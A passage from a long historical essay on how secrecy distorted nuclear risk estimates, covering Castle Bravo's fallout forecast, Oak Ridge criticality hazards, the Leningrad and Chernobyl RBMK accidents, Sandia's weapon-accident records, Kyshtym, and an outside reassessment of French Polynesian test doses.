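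The evidence supports them on that point. Photographs taken half an hour after the shot show the lower part of the cloud hanging over Bikini, as forecast, so the low winds that worried Weisgall did not carry the fallout to Rongelap. The commanders moved the ships because they expected trouble at Bikini. But Weisgall's complaint also raises the question of whom the task force chose to protect when it was uncertain. Before the Mike test in 1952, it had evacuated Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll. Before Castle, planners had a smaller budget and wanted to make every effort to avoid evacuations. The commanders moved the ships back 20 miles for safety, but the islanders stayed where they were and received no instructions.

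Some Marshallese suspected worse than a failed forecast. Tony de Brum, a Marshallese senator, argued that the Americans had planned Project 4.1, their medical study of the exposed islanders, before the shot, because the project appeared in a document dated November 1953. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, a clerk attached the entry in 1954 without dating it. Staff amended old copies this way because the rules made secret documents troublesome to reissue. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who belonged to neither of their institutions, thinks they did a fairly good job of debunking the charge. But in *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013), he still calls the disaster "utterly avoidable", even with all the uncertainty about yield and weather.

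In April 1954 the Marshallese petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests, or at least to require precautions, safety instruction and compensation. The United States replied that their suggestions were reasonable but that there was no medical reason to expect permanent effects on the islanders' general health. This was another bad forecast; Kunkle and Ristvet have no doubt that the fallout harmed the health of the Rongelap evacuees, especially the children.

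### The missing debris from the Mike test

Much of the support for the idea that the stratosphere would hold the debris came from the Mike test. Clarkson and Graves wrote in their April 1954 memorandum that "only about 5 percent of the total debris could ever be accounted for". The rest might have stayed in the stratosphere, or it might have fallen into the sea where nobody was measuring.

Wellerstein (2014) explains in *Castle Bravo at 60* that the wind carried most of Mike's fallout north over open ocean, but monitors mapped only the small part that went south. That made the fallout look far more local than it was. Kennedy reports that the ship *Horizon* ran into fallout about 100 nautical miles north-northeast of the explosion and had to steam some 28 miles south to get out of it. Although one ship's encounter could not show how much debris had come down, it should have raised doubts,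 because it showed that a large surface explosion could drop fallout at about Rongelap's distance from Bikini.

Government scientists noticed the gap in fallout measurements before Bravo. In December 1953, participants at a meeting of Project Sunshine, a study of worldwide fallout sponsored by the research institute RAND, concluded that if Mike's debris had fallen out, "there was no fall-out measurement to detect it". Eisenbud attended, and his laboratory later had a supervisor aboard Bravo's command ship. Kunkle and Ristvet call the conclusion very important but do not say whether the forecasters heard of it in the roughly eleven weeks before the shot.

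The task force also had photographs of Mike's cloud from the first hour after the explosion. Kunkle and Ristvet use them to show that the bomb did not change the weather, but do not say how wide the cloud grew. If it spread at all like the cloud from the smaller Union shot, the photographs showed a cloud much wider than 15 miles. The forecasters had a reason to disregard the width of the upper cloud, because they expected nothing dangerous to fall from it soon enough to matter. That assumption was wrong, which made their estimate of the cloud's width wrong as well.

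### Who could see the doubts?

In March 1953, a year before Bravo, the task force's weather officer, Commander Elbert Pate, wrote that the stratosphere would trap most of the debris from very large explosions and that the debris would come down slowly. He wanted to relax the rule that high-altitude winds must blow away from inhabited islands, and a senior staff officer, Lieutenant Colonel William Cowart, agreed. The task force kept the rule because nobody had definite proof that the debris would stay up there.

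Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, wrote to Graves on 17 July 1953. He mostly disputed Pate's separate theory that hydrogen bombs could disturb the weather, but he also reported possible fallout from the part of Mike's cloud that had entered the stratosphere. This was close to the objection that could have corrected the Bravo forecast. The forecasters seem to have considered it of no practical importance, because their assumed rate of fall gave such debris more than 12 hours to disperse and decay. When they set the wind rule, they refused to rely on debris staying trapped in the stratosphere, but their maps left out the upper cloud.

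Few people could have pointed this out. Plank was writing about a Secret report by Pate and Clarence Palmer, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. The government did not release the report until 1983. In January 1954 Graves asked experts at another agency, the US Weather Bureau, to review it, but he did so because of a dispute about bombs and the weather. The bureau was also studying local fallout for the Atomic Energy Commission under a contract worth about $13,000, but Kennedy describes this as a study of the tests in Nevada, so it did not cover the Pacific.

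Fallout forecasting was not tightly compartmentalized within the program. Kennedy writes that everyone was welcome to try it, although weather officers mostly handled the winds and radiation staff mostly handled the doses. The commanders also were not certain that the atolls were safe. Thomas Shipman, who led the health division at Los Alamos, warned in 1953 that nobody could ever be sure fallout would miss inhabited islands. That December, Clarkson told the Navy's Pacific command that there was a remote chance of dangerous fallout on populated atolls. The Navy declined to keep ships ready for an evacuation and turned down an offer of radiation badges for the islanders.

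Graves received Plank's letter more than seven months before the shot, so secrecy did not keep the crucial doubt from everyone who needed it. It more likely kept the argument among a few busy people who had a test to run. Without knowing anything about the bomb, a meteorologist or a specialist in volcanic ash could have asked what would happen to coarse grains in a wide cloud. Answering would have required the height and width of Mike's cloud and an honest account of where the monitors had looked. Some of this information was evidently safe to publish, because in 1956 *Science* printed an article on how the debris from Mike and Bravo had traveled, with the winds at the time of each shot. Even with full access, though, a reviewer would have lacked the fallout measurements that nobody had made.

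### The wind-shift story

The first public explanation was wrong. On 31 March 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, announced that the wind had shifted south, contrary to the forecast, and put the islands in the path of the fallout. Nine days later the task force told the commission's headquarters that the actual winds had differed only slightly from the forecast. Clarkson and Graves put the difference at about 10 degrees in the important upper layers, which was within normal forecast error. The weather officers complained that Strauss had made them look bad.

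Strauss may have believed what he said. Kunkle and Ristvet suggest that he relied on a briefing that day, which described the heavy fallout as a strip only about 20 miles wide. A strip that narrow would fit a small cloud blown off course. But two days later, a general told the commission's scientific advisers that heavy particles had fallen from the cloud's dome, which made the source much wider. The correct explanation was available at the top of the commission by early April, but the public explanation did not change.

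In February 1955, Strauss again referred to an "unexpected shift" in the high-altitude winds, this time to explain why the fallout had missed the commission's measuring rafts (*The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, 1955). Wellerstein repeated the story of the wind shift as late as 2014, a year after he had put Kunkle and Ristvet's report online.

People inside the program learned faster than those outside it. According to Kennedy, the forecasters used the Bravo data to develop new methods and got through the rest of the series without another such accident. The public heard that an unlucky wind was to blame, which made the fallout sound like a freak accident. The real explanation was more alarming, because any large hydrogen bomb exploded on the ground might produce similar fallout.

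Some insiders disliked the secrecy about the islanders too. When Graves heard that the commission intended to announce their evacuation only if forced to, he wrote that he would regret any impression that "we are being furtive".

Islanders who asked for records years later had a similar problem. In May 1979 de Brum asked the US government what sailors had found when they tested soil and water on his home atoll, Likiep, in the week after Bravo. It replied that no available data gave the results, although they were in the task force's own radiation report. Kunkle and Ristvet blame poor scholarship rather than classification. But by their own dates, the government declassified the relevant parts of that report only in June 1979, the month after he asked.

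### What outsiders worked out

The *Lucky Dragon* carried the ash to Japan, beyond the reach of American secrecy rules. Japan had no atomic secrecy law, so when Japanese scientists analyzed the ash, the results reached the press. American specialists offered to help treat the crew but, for security reasons, would not tell the Japanese doctors what the ash contained. The Japanese in turn gave the Americans little ash and limited access to the patients, who feared becoming experimental subjects. Eisenbud went to Japan and reported an estimated dose of about 70 roentgens for the crew, but warned that the true dose might be many times higher. The National Security Archive cites later research that put it at 290.

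The commission published its own account on 15 February 1955, almost a year after the shot. Strauss described a contaminated area about 220 miles long and up to 40 miles wide. He wrote that survival across some 7,000 square miles might have depended on prompt evacuation or shelter. The commission estimated that spending 36 hours outdoors without protection would have threatened the lives of nearly everyone as far as 140 miles downwind, about half of people at 160 miles, and 5 or 10 percent at 190 miles.

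The same report shows how close Rongelap's residents came to a much larger dose. Over those 36 hours, a person in the uninhabited northwest of the atoll would have received 2,300 roentgens, compared with 150 farther south. The commission had measurements from only 25 points on five atolls and calculated the rest. It also reassured readers that the average American had received about as much radiation from all nuclear explosions to date as from one chest X-ray.

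Other scientists could now check the account. In a 1955 article, the physicist Joseph Rotblat argued that most of Bravo's energy had come from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, which leaves radioactive fragments behind. If so, the heavy fallout resulted from how the bomb worked, and another bomb of the same kind would produce it again. The same year, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, probably by the American physicist Ralph Lapp, stated that fallout had reached the ground 110 miles away in only five hours. The forecasters had expected it to take at least 12 hours to reach Rongelap.

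Emanuel, who worked in the Soviet nuclear program, soon read both articles. In *Regarding the Nature of the Fallout Path of the Hydrogen Bomb* (1955), he combined them with the dose table the commission had published in February. He had no debris from Bravo, so he scaled up the fallout from a much smaller Soviet explosion and compared the result with the American figures. The two matched almost completely if he assumed that all of Bravo's energy had come from fission, and he concluded that the bomb had contained a great deal of fissile material.

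Publishing the doses therefore helped a rival weapons program learn something about the bomb. Emanuel needed the doses at particular distances for his calculation, but a householder needed to know only that the danger could extend well over 100 miles downwind and that a basement would cut the radiation to about a tenth. The commission could probably have published that much in the spring of 1954 without revealing the doses at each distance.

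## When has compartmentalization hidden a danger from the people running it?

Before Castle Bravo, at least one doubt about the fallout forecast had reached the test's scientific director. Compartmentalization can do more harm when it leaves the people running a dangerous operation unaware that anyone has doubts. This happened at the wartime uranium plants in Tennessee and, to some extent, in the Soviet reactor program and the American nuclear arsenal. In the two later cases, though, much of the trouble came from people who had the information and did little with it.

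### Uranium at Oak Ridge

The plants at Oak Ridge separated the rare kind of uranium needed for a bomb from the common kind. If too much of the rare kind collects in one place, a chain reaction can start by itself. Engineers call this a criticality accident. It gives off a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby, though it does not explode like a bomb. Water makes such an accident more likely because it slows neutrons, the particles that carry the chain reaction, and slow neutrons split uranium more readily.

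Physicists at Los Alamos considered this elementary, but the Oak Ridge staff who would be storing and moving the uranium had never heard it. Richard Feynman, a young group leader in the Los Alamos theoretical division during the war, recalled this about thirty years later in his talk *Los Alamos From Below*.

In Richard Feynman's telling, the danger was discovered by luck. Oak Ridge was having trouble measuring how much uranium-235 its samples contained, and instructions from Los Alamos did not help. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, asked to visit the plant. The Army refused because its policy was to keep all information about Los Alamos in one place, and it relented only when Segrè insisted that the measurements would never work otherwise. At the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way.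 They said they would, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode. The Army complained that he had upset everyone and said this showed that the plant should never have been given any information.

The Army had considered the danger. It knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much in purified form, so it concluded that there was no risk. The estimate was wrong because it ignored water, an error Ord and colleagues would call a model failure. Almost any physicist at Los Alamos could have corrected it immediately, but the physicists did not know how the plant would handle its uranium.

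Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the whole Oak Ridge plant and note where uranium would collect, while two groups at Los Alamos calculated what was safe. Feynman, who delivered the results, found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but had missed the boxes on the other side of the same wall. Neither site could estimate the danger alone, because the physics was known at Los Alamos and the floor plan at Oak Ridge.

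The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff the safety rules without the reasons for them. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules without understanding them. He added, in words Oppenheimer had given him, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought for a few minutes and agreed. It took a laboratory director's authority to get around Groves's secrecy rule.

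Feynman was a famous storyteller, and the dialogue rests on his memory, but other sources give the outline some support. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that he went to Oak Ridge briefly to help the staff with safety. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*, a local site history, the gaseous diffusion plant, one of several separation plants at Oak Ridge, had no research group working on the problem until late 1945. However, the plant's designers may have recognized the danger early and guarded against it as well as they knew how. If so, some managers at Oak Ridge understood more than the story implies, and the ignorance was worst among the people who handled the material. Feynman's remark that the plant "would have blown up" is also imprecise, because a lethal burst of radiation was more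 likely than an explosion.

Even with those caveats, this case is strong evidence that secrecy can cause a bad risk estimate, because physicists in the same project already knew the missing fact.

Knowing the physics was not enough to keep people safe, though. Louis Slotin, a Los Alamos expert on this hazard, died after a tool slipped during an experiment in May 1946. Weeks earlier, he had been teaching his hand-stacking technique to Dixon Callihan of Oak Ridge. Once Oak Ridge had the information, it took more care than Slotin had. Callihan went on to design a laboratory there whose operators worked by remote control from behind shielding. In 1968 he reported that a uranium solution had accidentally gone critical in a later, well-shielded Oak Ridge building, and that nobody had received a measurable dose.

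### The accident before Chernobyl

Unit 4 of the Chernobyl power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of its emergency power supply. That August, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident through an extremely improbable combination of violations. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found this plausible. After two Soviet committees re-examined the evidence, the advisers revised their view in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7.

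The reactor was an RBMK, a large Soviet type cooled by boiling water, and it had two dangerous properties. First, more steam in the core could speed up the chain reaction, which made still more steam. Second, an emergency shutdown could briefly speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core. Operators stopped the reactor by lowering control rods into the core, but each rod had a graphite section at its lower end, which pushed water out of the way if the rod started from its highest position. Both problems were worst when the operators had pulled nearly all the rods out, so safety depended heavily on how many were still in. Soviet engineers expressed this as a margin, counted in equivalent rods.

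Part of this danger had already appeared on 30 November 1975 at Unit 1 of the Leningrad station, the first RBMK. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, reconstruct the night mostly from memoirs. An operator disconnected the wrong generator, and the reactor shut itself down. After a shutdown, xenon builds up in the fuel and suppresses the reaction, so the safe course was to wait. The shift instead pulled out almost all the control rods to force the reactor back to power. Only one region of the core regained power, and it overheated. A fuel channel burst, and nearly a hundred fuel assemblies later had to be removed. Radioactive material spread over the surrounding area, and nobody warned the public.

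The Leningrad station belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the Soviet nuclear weapons program, while Chernobyl belonged to the power ministry. The weapons ministry ran its own investigation of the accident and, according to Yusov and colleagues, did not let the power ministry's staff take part or read the findings. Vitaly Borets, a Chernobyl engineer training at Leningrad, came to the control room the day after the accident and asked to see the log. The staff refused because the station's director had forbidden them to share such information with people from the power ministry.

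By 1976, a ministry commission had understood that the reactor's own characteristics were to blame for the accident, according to a Soviet committee report reprinted by the IAEA. The official explanation was still a manufacturing defect in the fuel channel. The commission wanted further work on a faster emergency shutdown system, but RBMK reactors got one only after 1986. The managers of the other RBMK stations never learned the real causes.

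After the Leningrad accident, operators received a new rule requiring them to shut the reactor down if the margin fell below 15 rods. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff at his and other stations thought the rule was meant to keep power even across the core. Nobody had told them that a low margin made the reactor itself less stable. The equipment that calculated the margin reinforced this belief, because it was about 50 meters from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result and triggered no alarm. Chernobyl's operators broke the rule for several hours on 25 April and again before the explosion.

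This is close to the rules without reasons that the colonel at Oak Ridge had wanted, and it had the result Feynman predicted. But better information might not have prevented the accident, because Leningrad's operators also regularly broke the regulations. The station put its electricity quota first, and a shift could lose its bonus. Vitaly Abakumov, an engineer on duty that night, insists that following the rules would have prevented any serious accident. He also says that a colleague had got around a protection system by adjusting the detector signals. A former employee wrote in an anonymous comment that the staff also hid a good deal from the investigators. Yusov and colleagues conclude that production pressure and human choices played the main role at Leningrad, and they treat the secrecy afterward as one of the indirect causes of Chernobyl.

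Chernobyl had also had its own accident, a fuel failure at Unit 1 in 1982, and the separation between ministries did not keep its staff from knowing about it. The IAEA's advisers found that the lessons of the two accidents led to very limited changes at most.

### A flaw that the plants had heard about

In late 1983, physicists starting up a new RBMK reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, found by experiment that lowering the control rods could speed up the reaction. Tests at about the same time showed the same effect at Chernobyl Unit 4, the reactor that exploded two and a half years later.

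The chief designer told the other RBMK stations about this discovery, so secrecy did not confine it to one compartment. He also said that he would limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but he never did, and the IAEA's advisers wrote that "apparently the matter was forgotten". The teams that had run the tests proposed several remedies, but nobody carried them out before the accident. The reactor's scientific managers warned that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. Most people seem to have believed that the conditions in which the flaw mattered would never arise.

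Even the designer's proposed limit was poor, because it would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods when the regulations already required 15.

So word of the flaw had reached the stations, but the operators at the controls did not understand what it could do. The Soviet committee blamed the designers for failing to warn them, and thought that the designers themselves had not grasped that the defects could cause a disaster. In their original safety analysis, the designers had concluded that a reactor that lost all its cooling water would shut itself down, but later calculations showed that it would run out of control. Measurements at the stations had pointed to strong steam feedback from 1973 on, and none of the designers, operators or regulators properly explained why these didn't match the analysis. The committee partly blamed outdated Soviet computers and software. Until 1984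 the nuclear regulator was a division of the weapons ministry, which may also help explain why it did not press harder.

Foreign experts found the rod flaw quickly once they had the data. At Vienna in 1986, the Soviet delegation described the rods and the state of the core. Some Western analysts then had trouble reproducing the published power surge from steam alone, so they looked for another mechanism and suggested the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect in 1987. It helped the analysts greatly to know that an explosion had happened, but their work suggests that an open design review could have found the flaw years earlier.

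Outside critics would have told the Soviet program something it learned for itself in 1983. By then, nobody in the program had both the power and the motive to insist on a repair. Less than six weeks after the Chernobyl explosion, the designers announced a list of improvements, and the committee noted that clear proposals to fix all the defects of the shutdown system had existed before the accident. Outside critics might have forced the repair earlier, though that is mostly a guess about politics.

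Dyatlov, who was in charge of the fatal test, disputed in Nuclear Engineering International that better explanations would have helped. He argued that if a reactor can explode in conditions its operators cannot avoid, the only answer is to ban it. He had an obvious interest in blaming the designers, and the IAEA's advisers still thought the operators had acted very badly, especially by changing the test on the spot when the reactor would not reach the planned power. But he was right that the bad design was itself a cause, since it made the explosion possible. The operators brought the reactor to its most dangerous state, and because of the secrecy about Leningrad, they lacked a good reason to stop.

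### What Sandia's engineers knew about weapon accidents

Sandia National Laboratories engineers many of the electrical and safety parts of American nuclear weapons, and its staff needed to know what happened to those parts when a bomber crashed or burned. But the military had custody of most of the weapons, and the Pentagon's policy was neither to confirm nor deny an accident unless it was obvious to the public. Bob Peurifoy, who joined Sandia in 1952, later said that he had been unaware of many accidents "because I had no access to the information". The journalist Eric Schlosser wrote in *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear weapon safety, that the United States often kept secrets from its own weapon designers more effectively than from the Soviet Union.

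Documents released since then support a narrower claim. The National Security Archive (2022) describes how Sandia staff routinely took part in accident investigations. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming sequence as it fell, and a single switch, still in its safe position, prevented a detonation. Sandia had written this up by February. It also reported on a December 1964 accident at a missile silo in South Dakota, where a warhead fell about 75 feet to the floor.

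What Sandia's engineers lacked for years was the full record.

| When | What reached Sandia |
|---|---|
| February 1961 | Detailed findings on Goldsboro, for the investigators |
| January 1965 | Detailed findings on the silo accident |
| 1968–1969 | A much wider set of accident reports, for William Stevens, the first head of Sandia's new safety department |
| From September 1973 | All the known accident reports, which Peurifoy read as the new director of weapon development |

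Both men were shocked to realize how vulnerable the weapons were, according to PBS's *The Accident Report*, a short film about the two men. Peurifoy had by then worked at Sandia for more than twenty years, and he said the reports "scared the hell out of me".

The number of accidents was part of the shock. Between 1950 and 1968, more than a thousand weapons were involved in accidents or incidents, though the military classed only 31 events as serious enough to be "Broken Arrows". In a 2013 Nextgov *Q&A*, under a headline about the Pentagon underreporting accidents, Schlosser recalled that he first heard about the accident at Damascus, Arkansas, from someone in the Air Force. An engineer who heard about accidents one at a time could feel reassured that the safety devices had worked each time.

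The full record supported much less confidence. Stevens learned that 23 weapons had been directly exposed to fire without detonating. If each exposure had carried a one in fifty chance of a nuclear detonation, the chance of getting through all 23 without one would still have been about 63%. The record was therefore compatible with a risk thousands of times higher than the one in a million that weapon designers usually quoted.

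Stevens also noticed that the one-in-a-million figure had no units, so it was unclear whether the risk was per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. If it was per weapon, and the country had about 10,000 weapons, the national risk was about one in a hundred. Anyone who used the figure could have noticed the missing units without seeing secret accident reports, so compartmentalization can explain only part of the complacency.

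Sandia knew of the problem before 1968. In October 1961 its safety staff finished a report on accidental and unauthorized detonations, which warned against ever assuming that the risk of equipment failure was negligible. Stevens helped write the report and argued in it for more secrecy. Although the information in the manuals for weapon handlers could make a careful crew safer, he thought they explained so much that a disloyal handler could learn how to misuse a weapon. He recommended restricting their distribution and including fewer unnecessary details.

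Senior officials had been warned of the danger by the end of 1974, so ignorance is not a good explanation for delays after that. That year Sandia's vice president, Glenn Fowler, told the government in a letter that seven kinds of air-delivered weapon needed safety improvements or retirement. Sandia's staff showed officials a board of weapon parts it had burned and crushed. Stevens recalled that some officials reacted so angrily that their comments "defied reason", and that the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly delayed. Sandia's own management had also been unenthusiastic, partly because a recall would suggest that the laboratory had made mistakes.

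The dispute over one of these weapons, a short-range missile carried on bombers, lasted until 1990. By then a senator had taken an interest, the laboratory directors had testified to Congress, a panel of cleared scientists had studied the problem, and the *Washington Post* had made it public. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney then banned the missile from bombers on peacetime alert. For most of those sixteen years, officials had heard the warning from their own experts, but secrecy spared them from having to defend their response publicly.

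Stevens later wrote the laboratory's own history of these disputes, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001; S2C stands for safety, security and use control), and meant it to reach as many weapon specialists as possible. Reviewers thought it too detailed for wide circulation, so he prepared a shorter version that left out the outcomes of some contentious events. The Department of Energy also classified the shorter version. The National Security Archive requested it in 2014 and published a redacted copy in 2022, so its lessons about past secrecy took two decades to become public.

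### Learning from accidents that almost happened

The political scientist Scott Sagan gave the best-known general account of this problem in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and false alarms in the American nuclear forces. He compared two schools of thought. Charles Perrow's "normal accidents" theory holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly sets off others. High-reliability theorists, several of them at Berkeley, studied organizations that did hazardous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited backup systems, a strong shared culture, constant learning from mistakes and leaders who put safety first.

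Sagan found so many close calls with nuclear weapons that he largely sided with Perrow, although the absence of any accidental detonation had seemed to support the optimists. He thought secrecy was one of several reasons organizations learn poorly from near-accidents. Near-accidents are also ambiguous. Goldsboro could show that the safety switch worked or that only one switch had prevented a detonation. People who fear blame have reason to leave things out of their reports, and their superiors have reason to prefer the flattering interpretation. Secrecy makes this worse because neighboring units never hear about the event and outsiders cannot propose the less flattering interpretation.

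When Sandia engineers offered the Air Force a "goofproofer", a device to guard against handling errors, officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. An organization that takes that view will not collect good data on its own mistakes, whether or not it classifies them.

Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, replied in 1994 that Sagan had set up a straw man. He and his colleagues had never claimed that good management could rule out accidents. They had described how some unusual organizations behaved, and thought that both schools could be right about different things. Their work also suggests that people can keep secrets from outsiders and still be honest with each other. Aircraft carriers keep many military secrets, yet in one often-repeated story from this research, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck. The ship diverted its aircraft until the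 crew found the tool, and his commander praised him in front of them.

The reply is fair, but it is less reassuring for a closed program than it seems. People on a flight deck get quick, frequent feedback and can all see the same accident. The crews at Oak Ridge and Chernobyl were handling rare dangers whose earlier signs had appeared in another building or another ministry. Candor within the crew could not have revealed those signs, because nobody in the crew had been told about them.

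### An accident missing from the record

Secrecy sometimes hides a whole accident from everyone who might learn from it. On 29 September 1957 (Russian Life, 2016), a tank of radioactive waste exploded near Kyshtym, in the Urals, at a plant that made plutonium for weapons. The Soviet government concealed the accident for more than thirty years. The blog Window on Eurasia (2025) ranks it as the third largest in nuclear history, after Chernobyl and Fukushima.

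Within a few years of an accident there, the US Central Intelligence Agency had reports of it but did not publish them. It released some in 1977 after a Freedom of Information Act request. Critics of nuclear power have suggested that the agency wanted to protect the young American nuclear industry, but it may have wanted only to protect its sources. The released reports do not show why it withheld them.

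Anyone who estimated the danger of storing nuclear waste from the public record was missing the most important event, the explosion of a waste tank. American weapons plants also kept liquid waste in tanks. Adding one accident to the count might not have changed a numerical estimate very much. Under a simple statistical rule that starts from even odds, 1,000 tank-years without an explosion give a risk of about one in 1,000 per tank per year, and a single explosion raises it to about two in 1,000. It mattered more that analysts didn't know such a tank could explode at all, because an expert who has never heard of a mechanism may leave it out of the analysis.

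In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, mentioned the disaster in *New Scientist*, apparently assuming that Western specialists already knew about it. Sir John Hill, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as rubbish. Medvedev then searched Soviet journals for studies of radioactive contamination in lakes, plants and animals, which had been published with no explanation of where the radioactivity came from. Scientists at Oak Ridge did the same, and by 1980 they had worked out from the open literature roughly where the contamination lay and what had probably caused it.

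## What did outsiders find when they redid closed nuclear estimates?

The scientists who worked out what happened in the Kyshtym accident never saw the Soviet files. In French Polynesia, outsiders later obtained the government's own measurements and used them to repeat its calculations, making it possible to identify the inputs that kept the official estimate low. A case like this can show what went wrong in one closed estimate, but not how often such estimates are wrong, because people mostly recheck the ones they already distrust.

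### How the French doses became official

Between 1966 and 1974, France set off 41 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere at the Pacific atolls of Moruroa and Fangataufa. At least six of them dropped significant fallout on inhabited islands. In 2006 the military division of the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which had designed the bombs, published estimates of the doses islanders had received from those six.

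The state later used the estimates to decide who got compensation. A 2010 law offered it to people who had been in the test areas and had developed one of the cancers on a list, which now has 23. Nobody can tell whether fallout caused a particular person's cancer, so the law presumed that it had. But the compensation committee, CIVEN, could reject a claim if it judged the risk negligible, and the state turned down 97% of claims up to 2017. Since a law of December 2018, CIVEN can reject a claim only if it shows that the claimant could not have received 1 millisievert in any year. The millisievert measures radiation dose by its likely effect on the body, and the average person gets two or three a year from natural sources. The 2018 test depends on the highest dose someone might have received, not the average.

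In *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests*, Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed (2022) found that hardly anyone had checked the CEA's work. The 2006 studies did not cite the records behind their figures or analyze their own uncertainty, and they covered three of the more than 50 inhabited islands and atolls. CIVEN admitted that it had never verified the calculations. The IAEA had organized an expert review in 2009 and 2010, but the reviewers assumed that all the data and calculations were correct, so they could assess the method but not detect wrong numbers.

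In 2013 the government declassified records from the two services that the military and the CEA ran jointly to measure radiation and test food during the tests. Philippe and colleagues went through more than 200 of these documents. They kept the CEA's method but checked its inputs against the original records and replaced the inputs they thought were wrong. Where no record was available, they kept the CEA's figure. For islands without measurements, they used historical weather data and HYSPLIT, an American model of how winds carry particles, to simulate the path of the fallout cloud.

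The outside researchers concluded that the official upper-bound doses were too low by factors of 2 to 10. About 110,000 people, 90% of the territory's population in 1974, could have received more than 1 millisievert in a year. That was roughly ten times as many people as the official estimates implied.

The factor of 10 and the 110,000 people come from different tests. The largest correction was for Rigel, a 1966 test with few measurements. Its fallout reached remote communities with a total of about 600 people. For four other tests that affected the same communities, the factors were between 1.5 and 4. Nearly all of the 110,000 people lived in the path of the cloud from a single test, Centaure.

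### Centaure, reworked

France exploded Centaure under a balloon at Moruroa on 17 July 1974. The forecasters expected any fallout to go north, but they had misjudged the cloud, as the forecasters at Bravo had. Its top reached only 5,200 meters instead of the predicted 8,500, and the winds at that height carried it toward Tahiti, where two-thirds of the population lived. It arrived two days later, and heavy rain washed the radioactive particles onto the island.

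The CEA's calculation adds the doses from inhaled particles, the passing cloud, radiation from the ground, and contaminated food and drink. In this method, the first three doses are proportional to the amount of radioactive material that landed, so an error in that amount causes a proportional error in each of them.

The CEA estimated fallout elsewhere on Tahiti from readings at the island's main monitoring station, in Mahina. Its figure for the deposit at Mahina was 2.5 million becquerels per square meter (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), which included only what fell on 19 July. The total in the declassified records is 3.4 million, and another research group got the same total from the same documents. This correction raises the estimates for the first three sources by 36%.

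The CEA then estimated how much fallout had landed in the area of Papeete, the capital, where about 80,000 people lived. In 1974 monitors had measured radiation along the island's roads and mapped the results. On the original map, the deposit around Papeete was 0.1 to 0.3 times that at Mahina, but later official versions lowered the top of the range to 0.2. The CEA used 0.13. Philippe and colleagues used 0.3 and increased it by 30%, because readings away from the roads were up to 30% higher. This tripled the CEA's figure and, together with the corrected total, raised the estimates for the first three sources by a factor of about four. Allowing for measurement error at Mahina brought the factor to about six.

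The dose from food was harder to estimate because no one had measured the radioactivity of vegetables at the Papeete market that July. The CEA used figures from the Paea market, the lowest on the island. Philippe and colleagues used those from Hitiaa, the highest, reasoning that people in Papeete could just as well have eaten vegetables grown there. Their choice multiplied the dose from vegetables by 2.73.

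The table shows the effect on an adult in the Papeete area.

| Source of dose | CEA, 2006 (millisieverts) | Philippe and colleagues, upper bound (millisieverts) |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing in particles | 0.046 | 0.280 |
| Passing cloud | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Ground | 0.053 | 0.335 |
| Food and drink | 0.352 | 0.612 |
| Total | 0.45 | 1.24 |

Only some of these changes correct mistakes. Treating one day's fallout as the total was an error, and so was miscopying a map. The choice of vegetables is a judgment about how unlucky a resident to assume, and the adult result depends on it. With the CEA's food figures, the adult total would be about 0.98 millisieverts, just under the threshold. For a child of one or two, the new upper bound is 2.34 millisieverts, but the CEA's own figure of 1.19 was already above the threshold.

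Philippe and colleagues also found 1970s calculations in the declassified files that put Papeete's dose for 1974 above 1 millisievert. So the government's earlier, secret estimate was closer here to the outsiders' result than the one it published in 2006.

The CEA had not estimated doses from Centaure beyond Tahiti, although monitors had surveyed other islands. On Moorea, Bora-Bora, Raiatea and Huahine, the average deposit was about 0.3 times Mahina's, and one spot on Huahine had 2.5 times as much. Nobody had recorded how contaminated the food was. The simulation suggested that the cloud had crossed three more islands for which no measurements exist.

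The reassessment greatly increased the number of people who could claim compensation, but many of the 110,000 probably received less than the threshold dose. They are included because a dose above it cannot be ruled out. Even among those who received more, fallout would explain few of the cancers. Philippe and colleagues estimate that this population had about 10,000 cancers of the listed types between 1975 and 2020, roughly a hundred times the number that standard risk estimates would attribute to the radiation.

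### The atomic agency's reply

Philippe had first presented these findings in *Toxique*, a 2021 book with the journalist Tomas Statius. The CEA defended its estimates under oath before a parliamentary inquiry in March 2025. According to the hearing record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 19* (2025), Jérôme Demoment, the head of its military division, said that the CEA had re-examined its calculations in 2021 and confirmed them. He said that the largest doses from the tests were around 10 millisieverts and that most people had received far less than 5, the legal limit for the public at the time.

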